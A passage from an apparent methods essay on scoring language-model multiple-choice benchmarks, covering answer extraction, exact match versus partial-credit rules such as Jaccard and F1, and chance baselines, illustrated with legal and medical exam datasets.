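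In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) describe the random pick as standard practice for multiple-choice benchmarks. It gives credit for replies that may contain no answer, but very little on multi-answer items. Four options allow 15 possible sets of letters, so random picks would add less than one point in the same example.

Marking every unusual reply as a failure can distort scores more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost zero on JBE-QA for this reason, so its score is very weak evidence of how much Japanese law it knew.

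### The Polish comparison

Lasik and colleagues compared two complete procedures on the same exams. They tested 21 models on Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians, in which each question has five options and one correct answer. The older procedure, taken from an earlier benchmark, used a prompt that listed the letters A to E, included an instruction to choose the most probable answer if unsure, and ended with a sample reply, "Correct answer is B". Lasik and colleagues noticed that models tended to favour the letter in the sample.

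In their new prompt, they ask only for the correct answer, followed by a full stop, and give no sample or list of letters. They also introduced constrained generation, in which a program rules out all but the permitted tokens before the model samples each token. For example, a model might start its reply with "The" with 70% probability, "B" with 12%, and "A", "C" and "D" with 6% each. If only the four letters are allowed, the probability of "B" rises to 40% and that of each other letter to 20%.

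These are the average scores of five of the models over seven sets of exams:

| Model | Old procedure | New procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron3-70B | 16.8% | 55.8% |
| PLLuM-70B-Instruct | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.9% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 75.8% | 75.1% |

Eighteen of the 21 models scored higher under the new procedure, but the score of the strongest, Qwen3.5-122B, hardly changed. The ranking of some models also changed. The Polish model PLLuM-70B-Instruct went from more than 15 points behind Bielik-11B, a smaller Polish model, to slightly ahead of it.

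Lasik and colleagues changed the prompt and the generation method together, so their results can't show how much each contributed. They attribute the low scores under the old procedure to bias from the prompt, but that can't be the whole explanation. Under that procedure, Meditron3-70B scored 2.6% and 1.2% on the English versions of two of the exams, and Qwen3.5-9B scored 2.4% and 1.1%. A model that answered B every time would get about 20%. Scores this close to zero suggest that the program failed to read most of the replies.

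The two English exams also account for nearly all of Qwen3.5-9B's improvement. Its score rose by less than three points on each of the five sets of exams in Polish.

### Checking programs against human readers

Researchers can measure extraction errors directly by having people read the same replies. Qingchen Yu and colleagues did this in 2024 to test xFinder, a family of small models they had trained only to extract answers. The smallest xFinder model extracted the answer correctly from 93.4% of replies, compared with 74.4% for the best existing program based on regular expressions.

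In *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (2025), Francesco Molfese and colleagues also compared extraction methods with human judgement. They found that traditional methods often underestimated the models, but extractors based on language models made systematic errors of their own. In their tests, strict format instructions made answers easier to extract but left models less freedom to reason in writing.

Wang and colleagues used both kinds of extractor. For multiple-choice and numerical questions, their program tried a series of regular expressions and passed any reply it could not read to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Across all their benchmarks, the system obtained a usable result from 99.9% of replies, and human reviewers agreed with it on 98.7% of the 1,280 items they checked. For most benchmarks, the reviewers checked the items that the system had marked wrong or failed to read, so they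 could find correct answers that had been marked wrong but would have missed most of the wrong answers that had received credit.

The 74.4% and 98.7% figures come from different replies, questions and methods of checking, so the difference between them does not measure progress. It does suggest that regular expressions work much better when a second model handles the replies they can't parse. Newer models probably also follow formatting instructions more reliably.

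### Comparing the remedies

Constrained generation prevents unreadable replies, but if the restriction applies from the first token, the model has to answer before it has done any reasoning. A researcher can avoid this by letting the model reason freely and restricting only the final line. For questions with several correct answers, the restriction must also let the model write several answers and then stop. Lasik and colleagues allowed only the tokens that make up the numbers 1 to 20, so that models could list the correct statements. Some models ran the numbers together into longer ones, and the researchers had to drop the restriction in those cases.

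A structured format avoids some of these difficulties. The researcher asks for a data record with one field for the reasoning and another for a list of letters, and many APIs can enforce this format. The model can still reason before it answers, and the list stores "B" and "D" as separate items, so the researcher doesn't have to work out which separator the model used. A token limit can still cut the record off before the list of letters.

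Nowak and colleagues replaced the option letters with identical dashes, asked for the full text of the answer, and used a small model to find the option closest to it in meaning. In tests on 13 models, this cut the variance in accuracy across positions of the correct option to about a third, with only a small drop in average accuracy. The method looks less suitable for law, where two options may differ by a single "not" and the small model could rate them as very similar. It also selects exactly one option, so a researcher would have to adapt it for questions with several correct answers.

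Having a second model read every reply is the most flexible approach, since it can interpret "both the driver and his employer" as well as "B and D". But the second model may answer the question itself when the reply is vague. A careful prompt would include the options and the reply but not the answer key, and would let the second model report that the reply contains no clear answer.

Whichever method researchers choose, they can report for each model how many replies the program failed to read and how many reached the token limit. If they also publish the replies, others can extract the answers again with a better program without paying to rerun the models.

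### Extraction and current models

For the strongest models, extraction now makes little difference on single-answer items in English if the program is reasonably careful. Sugiura and colleagues found that missing knowledge was the most common cause of failure for most of their models. Cut-off replies were concentrated in five models, none of them among the leaders. Even so, Claude Fable 5 led GPT-6 Astra by only about two points overall, and a small difference in how the program extracted answers from their replies could shrink or widen a lead of that size.

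We can be less confident that programs record answers to multi-answer items correctly. The multiple-choice questions in the studies by Sugiura and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues require one option each, so their checks could not reveal a program that stops reading after the first letter. A researcher can test for this by counting the letters recorded for each reply. If the keys average two or three letters and nearly all recorded answers contain one, either the models are choosing too few options or the program is dropping some. Reading twenty replies should be enough to tell which.

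## Exact-match scoring when several options are correct

Once a program has recorded a model's answer as a set of letters, the researcher can mark it by exact match, which gives a point only if the answer is the same as the key. If *Kᵢ* is the set of correct options for item *i* and *Sᵢ* is the set the model chose, the score over *N* items is

EM = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1[*Sᵢ* = *Kᵢ*]

The term in brackets counts as 1 when the two sets are identical and as 0 when they differ in any way. In the original version of the cyclist's case, where the key is A and B, the rule works like this:

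| Answer | Mistake | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | None | 1 |
| A | Leaves out the employer | 0 |
| A, B, C | Adds the friend who sent the message | 0 |
| C, D | Both options wrong, both correct ones missing | 0 |

All three wrong answers get the same zero, however close they come to the key.

Labrak and colleagues call this measure the exact match ratio. Many other researchers call it accuracy. For example, Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *CyberSOCEval*, a test of cybersecurity skills, define accuracy as the share of questions for which a model selects all the correct options and no others. Exact match and ordinary accuracy are the same on single-answer items, so a reader who sees only the word "accuracy" can't tell whether a test has multi-answer items or how the researchers marked them.

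### What guessing would score

The chance level is the score that random guessing would produce. On a single-answer item with four options, it is one in four. On a multi-answer item with four options, each option can be in the answer or out of it, which makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations, or 15 if the guesser must choose at least one option. If the instructions also say that at least two options are correct, the four single-letter answers are ruled out and 11 remain.

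With *n* options, the number of possible answers is 2ⁿ − 1, or 2ⁿ − 1 − *n* if at least two must be correct:

| Options | One correct | Two or more correct | Any number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 4 (25%) | 1 in 11 (9.1%) | 1 in 15 (6.7%) |
| 5 | 1 in 5 (20%) | 1 in 26 (3.8%) | 1 in 31 (3.2%) |
| 10 | 1 in 10 (10%) | 1 in 1,013 (0.1%) | 1 in 1,023 (0.1%) |

Telling candidates how many options are correct also changes the odds of guessing correctly. The new US bar exam asks for two options out of six, which allows 15 pairs, so a blind guess succeeds one time in 15. With four options and two correct, it would succeed one time in six.

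The models that Deason and colleagues tested answered between 23% and 34% of the malware questions correctly. These scores are far above chance because the questions have up to ten options, any number of which may be correct. On an ordinary four-option exam, the same scores would be little or no better than guessing.

Many tests mix the two kinds of item, and the chance level of the whole test is then the average over its items. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026), researchers computed it this way for multiple-choice questions with different numbers of options. They found that two small models, which scored 22% and 31%, did not do significantly better than guessing. For a test with four options throughout, where a share *m* of the items has two or more correct options and the candidate knows which items these are, the formula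 is

chance = (1 − *m*)/4 + *m*/11

With half the items of each kind, this gives 17%.

The chance score also depends on the guessing strategy. In the French pharmacy dataset, 321 of the 622 test questions have one correct option out of five, and the rest have more. Guessing at random from all 31 possible answers would score 3.2%. Always naming a single random letter would score 10.3%, by getting a fifth of the single-answer questions right and none of the others. Someone who knew whether each question had one correct answer or several, and guessed accordingly, would score 12.2%. The best system that Labrak and colleagues trained had an exact match of 18.6%, which is much less impressive compared with 12.2% than with 3.2%. On the training questions, where single-answer items are rarer, naming one random letter would score only 5.5%.

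A single random-guessing score is therefore not enough for a mixed test. It is safer to compare the model with the best of a few simple guessing strategies.

### Small errors multiply

A multi-answer item scored by exact match is also harder for a candidate who isn't guessing. One misjudged option loses the point, as one misjudged statement does on the Japanese bar exam. A model that judges each option independently, and is right with probability *p* each time, therefore earns the point with probability *pᵏ*, where *k* is the total number of options. Both correct and incorrect options count toward *k* because the model loses the point if it misses a correct option or accepts a distractor.

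| Correct decisions per option | Exact match, 4 options | Exact match, 5 options |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 33% |
| 90% | 66% | 59% |
| 95% | 81% | 77% |
| 99% | 96% | 95% |

A model that judges 90% of options correctly would therefore fail about a third of four-option items and two fifths of five-option items. To reach an exact-match score of 90% on four-option items, it would have to judge 97.4% of options correctly.

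The same arithmetic can make steady progress look sudden. If an old model judges 80% of options correctly and a new one judges 95% correctly, exact match on five-option items rises from 33% to 77%. A reader who saw only the exact-match scores might conclude that the new model had gained an ability the old one lacked.

Single-answer items don't penalize errors in this way, because the candidate only has to find the best option. In the bee-sting item, a model may rate an antihistamine as a reasonable treatment and still get the point, as long as it rates adrenaline higher. If the question asked for every appropriate treatment, the model would have to decide whether the antihistamine was good enough, and it would lose the point if it made one wrong decision.

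### Why the decisions are not independent

The formula *pᵏ* assumes that mistakes on different options are independent. In practice they are connected, partly because all the options share one set of facts. A model that misreads the date of a contract may get every option wrong. Some items are also easier than others. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half the items and judges 80% of the options correctly on the other half. It judges 90% of options correctly overall, but its exact match on four-option items is 70% rather than the 66% the formula predicts.

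Options can also contradict each other. In one JEC-QA question, a boy steals from a house and kills a witness as he escapes. The options are robbery, theft, intentional homicide and no crime. Zhong and colleagues found that most of their systems, which predate modern language models, chose all four. A human candidate who accepts homicide will immediately reject "no crime", so that person does not judge the options independently.

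Exact match can differ from *pᵏ* because it depends on how the mistakes are spread across items. With 90% of decisions correct and four options per item, there are 40 mistakes for every 100 items. If no two fall on the same item, 40 items fail and exact match is 60%. If the mistakes come in groups of four, only ten items fail and exact match is 90%. For five options, the range is 50% to 90%. If mistakes are independent, exact match is 66% for four options and 59% for five, nearer the bottom of each range than the top. When mistakes cluster on hard items, exact match is likely to be somewhat higher than *pᵏ*. If researchers publish the chosen options, readers can count the mistakes directly.

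### MMCU and the 25% baseline

The 2023 Chinese benchmark MMCU shows how much the chance level can matter. *Measuring Massive Multitask Chinese Understanding* (Zeng, 2023) tested seven models, all now long out of date, on questions in medicine, law, psychology and education. In the paper's May 2023 version, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.512 in medicine and 0.239 in law without examples. An earlier version gives 0.494 and 0.259. Zeng described all the models' legal scores as close to random, and put random accuracy at approximately 25%.

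That figure is correct for single-answer questions with four options. But Zeng writes that each question may have one or several correct answers, and the 3,695 legal questions come from China's national legal exam, where multi-answer questions are common. The paper does not report how many of the questions have several correct answers or how Zeng marked them.

Past exam papers give a good idea of the likely share of MMCU questions with several correct options. In *DISC-LawLLM*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,000 questions from the 2018 to 2022 papers, and 463 had more than one correct option. If MMCU has the same mix and uses exact match, a guesser who knows whether each question has one or several correct options would score 17.6%. One who always names a single random letter would score 13.4%, and one who picks at random from all 15 combinations would score 6.7%.

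In the earlier version of the results, the weakest models scored close to the 13.4% expected in law from naming one random letter. MOSS, a model from Fudan University, scored 13.7%, and the small model bloomz_1b1 scored 14.1%. It is plausible that they named a single letter, because the prompt asked for the letter of the correct answer. If the chance level were 25%, MOSS would have scored 11 points below it on nearly 3,700 questions, which is too large a shortfall to be bad luck.

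Unreadable replies could also push a score below chance, but the program could evidently read many of MOSS's answers in other subjects, since MOSS scored 21.7% in medicine and 24.0% in education. A more generous marking rule wouldn't explain the low scores either. If Zeng had given a point for any one of the correct letters, the chance level would have been above 25%, and MOSS would have fallen even further below it.

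So "close to random" probably describes the weakest models but not GPT-3.5-turbo. Its score of 23.9% is about six points above the highest of the three chance levels, and the standard error on a test of this length is less than one point. Chance would reach 23.9% only if about 7% of the legal questions had several correct answers, which is unlikely because nearly half the questions on the exam they were drawn from do.

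Yue and colleagues' breakdown by question type supports this reading. GPT-3.5-turbo correctly answered 36.5% of their single-answer questions and 10.6% of their multi-answer questions, or 24.5% overall. The overall figure is almost exactly its MMCU score, but that may be partly luck, because Yue and colleagues selected their own questions and put solved examples in the prompt. The model clearly beat the 25% expected from guessing on single-answer questions, but its multi-answer score was barely above the 9.1% expected from guessing, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

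The breakdown also suggests that GPT-3.5-turbo's score on MMCU, which was 27 points higher in medicine than in law, may overstate how much more medicine it knew. If the medical questions mostly had one correct answer, which the paper doesn't state, the fairer comparison is between 51% in medicine and about 37% on legal questions with one correct answer. The format of the questions would then account for nearly half of the gap. Some of the rest may come from the source of the questions, since the medical ones were from university exams and the legal ones from a licensing exam that few candidates pass.

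### The case for exact match

Exact match is simple because the researcher has no weights or penalties to choose. Two teams with the same recorded answers and the same key will always compute the same score, whereas partial-credit rules come in several versions that can give different scores for the same answers.

Strict scoring is also reasonable when an incomplete answer is of little use. If the cyclist's lawyer sues only the driver, the cyclist may win a judgment that the driver can't pay, while the employer, who could have paid, is not in the case. A doctor who knows only two of the three drugs that a patient must avoid may prescribe the third. Some examining boards take the same view and give no marks for an incomplete answer, so a researcher estimating a model's mark on one of those exams has to use exact match on these items.

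Exact match also gives almost no credit for selecting every option. Only seven of the 622 test questions in the French pharmacy dataset have five correct options, so a program that always answered A, B, C, D and E would score 1.1% on exact match. Its Jaccard score would be 38.5%, almost the same as the 38.7% achieved by the best system that Labrak and colleagues trained. That system scored 16.7% on exact match.

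Under exact-match scoring, a program that always names one letter still earns some points on a mixed test, but it earns none if the researcher scores only the multi-answer items.

### The case against it

The main objection to exact match is that it discards partial knowledge. In *SATA-BENCH*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested 27 models on 1,604 questions in six fields, including law and biomedicine. Every question had at least two correct options. OpenAI's o3 had the highest exact-match score, at only 41.8%. Yet on average 87.5% of the options it chose were correct, and it found 81% of the correct ones. Its average Jaccard score was 74%. Questions it got completely right score 100%, so it must have averaged about 55% on the rest.

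Some of that partial credit would come from luck. A single random letter is right half the time when two of four options are correct, so a half-correct answer is weak evidence that a model has half the knowledge. The partial score therefore needs a proper chance level. Treating o3's failures as if the model had known nothing is still unjustified, because guesses would rarely overlap so much with the key on questions with up to 16 options. *SATA-BENCH* is also an unusually hard case for exact match. Xu and colleagues built its questions from collections of labelled texts, not from exams, and the legal ones have 15 options and about five correct answers each. Non-expert humans matched the whole key on 18% of the questions.

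The choice of measure can even decide which system ranks first. On the French pharmacy questions, BART-base, a general English model, got the most questions entirely right, with an exact-match score of 18.6%. BioBERT, trained on English biomedical text, had the highest Jaccard score, meaning its answers overlapped most with the keys on average.

Exact match also mixes the difficulty of a subject with the format of its questions, as MMCU illustrates. Adding a fifth option to every multi-answer item would lower a model's score even if the law and the model stayed the same. Li and colleagues report only one accuracy figure per model for the 500 JEC-QA questions in LexEval, 34.0% for GPT-4 and 19.0% for ChatGPT. They drew these questions at random from a part of JEC-QA in which 53% of the items have several correct answers. Someone who guessed, knowing only whether each item had one or several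 correct answers, would score about 17%, so ChatGPT may have done little better than chance. GPT-4 certainly did better, but it could have scored 34% by getting half the single-answer items and a fifth of the others right, or about a third of each. The difference matters to a developer because the first pattern points to a problem with the format and the second to gaps in legal knowledge.

These objections are serious when a paper reports only exact match, but much weaker when it also reports other figures. The most useful additional figure is also the easiest to produce, because it needs no new marking rule or model runs.

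### Reporting the two formats separately

Researchers can report separate scores for single-answer and multi-answer items, as Yue and colleagues did for nine models. The table shows five of these models on the national legal exam, with a combined score calculated from the number of items of each kind. The bottom row assumes a guesser who knows each item's type.

| Model | Single-answer (537 items) | Multi-answer (463 items) | Combined |
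|---|---|---|---|
| DISC-LawLLM | 42.1% | 19.9% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 36.5% | 10.6% | 24.5% |
| Lawyer LLaMA | 35.8% | 5.6% | 21.8% |
| Baichuan-13B-Chat | 31.5% | 10.2% | 21.6% |
| ChatGLM | 31.7% | 1.1% | 17.5% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 9.1% | 17.6% |

Lawyer LLaMA and Baichuan-13B-Chat are practically tied on the combined score, but Lawyer LLaMA did better on single-answer items and only about half as well as Baichuan on multi-answer items. ChatGLM probably knew some Chinese law, since it scored nearly seven points above chance on single-answer items, more than luck would normally produce. Its combined score is still the same as the random guesser's, because it got only five of the 463 multi-answer items right. Guessing at random among the 11 possible answers would have got many more. A result so far below chance suggests that the model often gave only one letter, or that the program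 failed to read its answers.

In all four Chinese exams for which Yue and colleagues report both single-answer and multi-answer scores, GPT-3.5-turbo scored between 20 and 26 points lower on the multi-answer questions. Examiners can use the multi-answer format for their harder topics, so some of this gap may come from the material rather than the scoring. Comparing the two scores can't show whether it does, because the two groups of questions cover different material.

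A better design tests the same knowledge in several formats. *MultifacetEval* (2024) tests each point of medical knowledge with several questions, including a multiple-choice, a multiple-answer and a true-or-false question. If a model picks the right drug from a list but fails to find every suitable drug, researchers can attribute the difference to the format with more confidence, because both questions cover the same topic. The drawback is that someone has to write the new questions, which no longer come from a real exam.

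Other researchers avoid the problem by leaving out multi-answer questions. In *TW-LegalBench*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026) kept 16,493 questions from Taiwanese professional exams, all with four options and one correct answer, and excluded every question for which the examiners accepted more than one answer, so that they could compute accuracy directly. For some of the excluded questions, the examiners may accept either A or C, perhaps after complaints about the wording. If the dataset stores that key as "A, C", exact match gives zero to a candidate who correctly answers A. A dataset that keeps such questions needs to record whether the letters in a key are alternatives or all required.

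Leaving out multi-answer questions makes scores easier to interpret and does little harm when an exam has few of them. On China's legal exam, however, it would remove questions worth up to two thirds of the points. Researchers using that exam would do better to keep both single-answer and multi-answer questions and report the number of questions, the exact-match score and the chance level for each type.

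## Partial credit in the exams and in research

Examining boards differ widely in how they score incomplete answers. Some give nothing for them, some give a point for each correct choice, and some also deduct points for wrong choices. Researchers mostly use other measures, borrowed from statistics and the study of search engines. A model's score on multi-answer items can therefore be far from the mark an examiner would give for the same answers.

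### Exams that give little or nothing

On the single-answer questions of China's legal exam, a candidate who marks a wrong option, several options or none gets no points. *2017 年国家司法考试真题及答案解析（卷一）* (2021), a commercial reprint of a paper from the old judicial exam, prints this rule above the questions. Exam guides usually describe multi-answer questions as all or nothing too, so a candidate who leaves out one correct option loses both points. That is probably right, but the printed rule doesn't confirm it, because it covers only single-answer questions, which have no partly correct answers. Multi-answer questions carry up to 200 of the exam's 300 points, so a researcher converting a model's answers into an exam mark should get the rule from the Ministry of Justice first.

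Japan's bar exam gives a little partial credit. As Shin explains, the examiners group some questions and award points for the whole group. If a group has at least three questions and is worth *n* points, one mistake reduces the mark to *n* − 2, and two mistakes reduce it to zero. In a group of five questions worth four points, a candidate who gets four right earns two points, and one who gets three right earns none.

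### Points for each correct choice

The new US bar exam gives more partial credit. According to NCBE, a question that asks for two options out of six is worth up to two points, and examiners give partial credit only in whole points. One correct choice and one wrong choice should therefore earn one point. A model that finds both correct options on 60% of these questions and one of them on another 30% would get 75% of the points, but its exact-match score would be 60%.

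Partial credit also raises the expected score from guessing. Someone who picks two of the six options at random gets both right only one time in 15, but earns two thirds of a point on average, or 33% of the maximum. A random guess on the exam's ordinary four-option questions earns 25% on average.

The NCLEX, the licensing exam for nurses in the United States, marked every question as right or wrong until April 2023, when the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN) introduced partial credit and several new types of question. In *Next Generation NCLEX Update*, Dickison uses questions about geography to explain the three marking rules.

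Plus/minus marking adds one point for each correct choice and subtracts one for each wrong choice. Suppose the question is which of five countries are in North America, and the correct answers are Mexico, Canada and the United States. A candidate who selects France, Mexico and Canada gets 2 − 1 = 1 point out of 3. A negative total counts as zero, according to the American Association of Colleges of Nursing (AACN). In an example from after the change, given by the US nursing initiative Campaign for Action (2023), a candidate earns one point for three correct choices and two wrong ones.

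NCSBN uses this rule when candidates may select as many options as they like. If the question asks for exactly three countries, it deducts nothing for wrong choices, and the same candidate gets 2 points. Without a deduction or a limit on the number of choices, candidates could get full marks by selecting everything.

The remaining rule covers choices that only make sense together. In Dickison's example, candidates complete two sentences of the form "The capital of … is …". A candidate who writes that the capital of France is Paris and the capital of Egypt is Japan gets one point for the first sentence and none for the second, because naming Egypt earns no credit without Cairo.

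### Why the points are not a percentage

The points on a nursing exam are also not the final result. NCSBN explains the next step in a webinar on the REx-PN, its exam for practical nurses in Canada. For questions marked right or wrong, the exam uses the Rasch model, in which the probability of a correct answer depends on the difference between the candidate's ability *θ* and the question's difficulty *b*:

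P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *θ*))

In the Rasch model, a candidate with an ability of −1.1 has a 25% probability of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly. The partial credit model extends this by applying a similar formula to each step between scores, from 0 to 1 point, from 1 to 2, and so on. The examiners then estimate the ability that best explains all the candidate's points.

The NCLEX is also adaptive, so a computer chooses most questions according to how well the candidate has done so far. Two candidates with the same percentage of points can therefore get different results if one had harder questions. A researcher can apply plus/minus marking to a fixed set of nursing questions, but the average score is not an NCLEX result.

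### Counting mismatches

Some exams score a multi-answer question by counting mismatches, which are correct options the candidate left out and wrong options the candidate selected. Taipei City Government's *複選題計分方式表* (2013), an official marking table, does this for questions with five options, at least two of them correct. A candidate with *k* mismatches gets (5 − 2*k*)/5 of the points, so one mismatch earns 60% and two earn 20%. A blank answer or one with more than two mismatches earns nothing.

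The score is the number of options judged correctly minus the number judged incorrectly, divided by five, with a minimum of zero. A candidate who guessed at random on each option would average zero if negative marks were allowed. Because they are not, guessing earns a small positive score on average.

French medical students are marked under a similar rule in an exam on critical reading of research articles. *CareMedEval dataset* (Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of it to mark language models. A perfect answer earns one point. One mismatch reduces the mark to 0.5, two reduce it to 0.25, and three or more reduce it to zero. A blank answer also gets zero. The examiners can label a correct option as essential or a wrong one as unacceptable. Omitting an essential option or selecting an unacceptable one gives zero, regardless of the rest of the answer. Bonzi and colleagues describe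 their version as inspired by the exam's rule, so it may not match the official rule exactly.

Of these rules, only this one accounts for how serious a mistake is. In a question about treating an allergic reaction, for example, examiners could mark adrenaline as essential and a drug that might kill the patient as unacceptable.

### Three research measures

Researchers usually compare the set of options the model chose, *S*, with the set in the key, *K*. Three measures are common:

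Jaccard score = |*S* ∩ *K*| / |*S* ∪ *K*|

F1 = 2|*S* ∩ *K*| / (|*S*| + |*K*|)

Per-option agreement = 1 − *m*/*n*

The vertical bars mean the number of options in a set. *S* ∩ *K* contains the options that are in both sets, and *S* ∪ *K* those that are in at least one. In the last formula, *m* is the number of mismatches and *n* the number of options in the question. Researchers compute the measure for each item and then average the results. F1 combines precision and recall as in JBE-QA, but here it covers the options of one item, while the JBE-QA score covers all the statements in the test together.

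For a single item, F1 and the Jaccard score *J* always rank two answers in the same order, because F1 = 2*J*/(1 + *J*). Averages over many items can rank two models differently. For example, a model with a Jaccard score of 0.5 on each of two items has the same average Jaccard score, 0.5, as a model with 1 on one item and 0 on the other. Their average F1 scores are 0.67 and 0.5, so F1 ranks the model with partial credit on both items higher.

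### The same answers under seven rules

Suppose a question has five options, A to E, and the key is A, C and D. If a model replies "A, C", it has chosen two of the three correct options and no incorrect ones. The Jaccard score is 2/3. Precision is 1 and recall is 2/3, which gives an F1 of 0.80. The model has judged four of the five options correctly, so per-option agreement is also 0.80.

The table shows the scores for this reply and three others, with the exam points converted to a share of the maximum.

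| Rule | A, C | A, C, D, E | A, C, E | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jaccard score | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Per-option agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Plus/minus marking | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| CareMedEval exam rule | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Taipei rule | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The CareMedEval scores assume that the question has no essential or unacceptable options. "A, C" would score zero if D were essential, and "A, C, D, E" would score zero if E were unacceptable.

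Under the Jaccard score and F1, adding a wrong option lowers the score less than leaving out a correct one. The other partial-credit rules in the table penalize the two mistakes equally, since they depend only on the number of mismatches, *m*. This includes plus/minus marking, where a candidate misses out on a point for each correct option left out and loses a point for each wrong option chosen, so the score is 1 − *m*/|*K*|, or zero if that is negative.

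Neither approach is right for every question. In a list of drugs a patient must avoid, an omission could be fatal, while an unnecessary entry may only rule out a useful treatment. In a list of people to sue, an extra name forces somebody to defend a hopeless claim.

Per-option agreement can also overstate performance when questions have many options. On the legal questions in *SATA-BENCH*, a program that never selected anything would score 67%, because about ten of the 15 options are wrong. It would score zero under the Jaccard score and F1, which ignore wrong options left unselected.

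### What guessing earns

Partial credit also raises the expected score from guessing. The next table uses the same question, with three correct options out of five. It gives the average score for choosing at random among the 31 possible answers and the score for selecting all five options.

| Rule | Random answer | All five options |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.03 | 0 |
| Jaccard score | 0.40 | 0.60 |
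| F1 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Per-option agreement | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Plus/minus marking | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| CareMedEval exam rule | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Taipei rule | 0.19 | 0.20 |

A model with no knowledge of the subject could get an F1 of 0.75 on this question. That is higher than the score for answering "A, C, E", although that answer probably reflects some knowledge. The exam rules are much harder to exploit, but they all still reward guessing to some extent.

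Selecting every option gives a Jaccard score equal to the share of options that are correct. Anyone with the answer key can quickly compute this baseline for a whole dataset, and it would be useful next to every published Jaccard score.

### Exact match and Jaccard on MediQAl

Bazoge reports both exact match and the Jaccard score for the 3,384 multi-answer test questions in MediQAl, so we can compare the two measures on the same answers. The models date from 2025 or earlier. We calculated the right-hand column below from the other two. It shows the average Jaccard score on the questions that a model did not get completely right.

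| Model | Exact match | Jaccard score | Jaccard on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 55.05% | 79.7% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.88% | 77.54% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 43.65% | 74.04% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.14% | 65.55% | 51% |
| Llama-3-70B-UltraMedical | 19.39% | 59.57% | 50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.47% | 60.29% | 51% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 7.33% | 45.5% | 41% |

The o3 model scored three times as high as Llama-3.3-70B by exact match, but only about a third higher by the Jaccard score. Someone who saw only the Jaccard scores might think the two models were fairly close.

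The right-hand column helps to explain this. When o3's answers didn't exactly match the key, they overlapped with it by 55% on average, compared with 51% for Llama-3.3-70B. Nearly all of o3's lead therefore comes from getting more questions completely right. o3's failures were probably on harder questions, so the similar figures don't mean that the two models are equally good at partial answers. But among the six larger models in the table, Jaccard scores differ in much the same way as exact-match scores, only by less.

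If MediQAl's questions have three correct options on average, a program that always selected all five would have a Jaccard score of 60%, almost exactly the same as Llama-3.3-70B's. The model's Jaccard score alone would therefore not be good evidence that it knew any medicine. Its exact-match score is better evidence, because it got 18% of the questions completely right. The program would score close to zero on that measure, since few questions have five correct options.

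The choice of measure also affects how large a weakness appears. Bazoge divides the questions into those that need understanding and those that need reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B's exact-match score falls by nearly half from the first group to the second, from 21.72% to 11.29%, while its Jaccard score falls by about a seventh, from 62.94% to 54.41%.

### Models that change places

The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models in the table rank differently on the two measures. UltraMedical, which has extra medical training, is ahead by 0.92 percentage points (about 31 questions) on exact match, while Llama-3.3-70B is ahead by 0.72 on the Jaccard score. The same reversal appears in both of Bazoge's groups, so UltraMedical may really be slightly better at complete answers and slightly worse at partial ones. But the gaps are so small that it would be more sensible to call the two models equal than to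 rank them.

Bonzi and colleagues found a similar pair. Their dataset, CareMedEval, has 534 questions on 37 medical research articles, with an average of 2.6 correct options out of five. They gave each model the full article and asked for the letters of the correct answers. Google's Gemma 3 27B and its medical version, MedGemma 27B, scored as follows:

| Model | Exact match | F1 | "Hamming score" | Exam rule |
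|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

MedGemma leads on exact match and trails on every other measure. Its lead is only about five questions, and Bonzi and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant.

Strong and weak models swap ranks much less often. GPT-4.1 came first on all four measures and Qwen3-32B second. Partial credit seems unlikely to reverse the order of two models with very different scores, but it can easily change which of two similar models ranks higher.

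Whether a model passes depends more on the scoring rule. Bonzi and colleagues use 70% as a reference point because French students need 14 points out of 20 to continue to the next stage. Under the exam rule that students face, GPT-4.1 scored 68% when it answered directly and 71% when the prompt asked it to reason first. By exact match, it scored only 53% even with reasoning. With reasoning, the model would therefore narrowly pass under the exam rule but clearly fail if its exact-match score were compared with the 70% mark.

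That 71% is only an estimate. The official exams have no public answer keys, so Bonzi and colleagues worked out the answers with a general practitioner. They labelled options as essential in just 23 questions and as unacceptable in 19. If the real examiners used these labels more often, the models' marks would be lower.

### Two meanings of "Hamming score"

The name "Hamming score" is confusing because researchers use it for different measures. Richard Hamming counted the positions at which two strings differ. If we write the key A, C, D as 10110 and the answer A, C as 10100, the strings differ in one position out of five. The natural meaning of the name would then be per-option agreement, which is 0.80 in this example.

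Bazoge gives the Jaccard formula for the Hamming score, so the same answer gets 0.67. Bonzi and colleagues describe their Hamming score in words as the share of options that the model labels correctly, which is per-option agreement.

But their numbers don't fit that description. One of their baselines picks between one and three options at random. With 2.6 correct options out of five, it should get a per-option agreement of about 0.50 and a Jaccard score of about 0.30. Bonzi and colleagues report 0.29, so they probably computed the Jaccard score as well.

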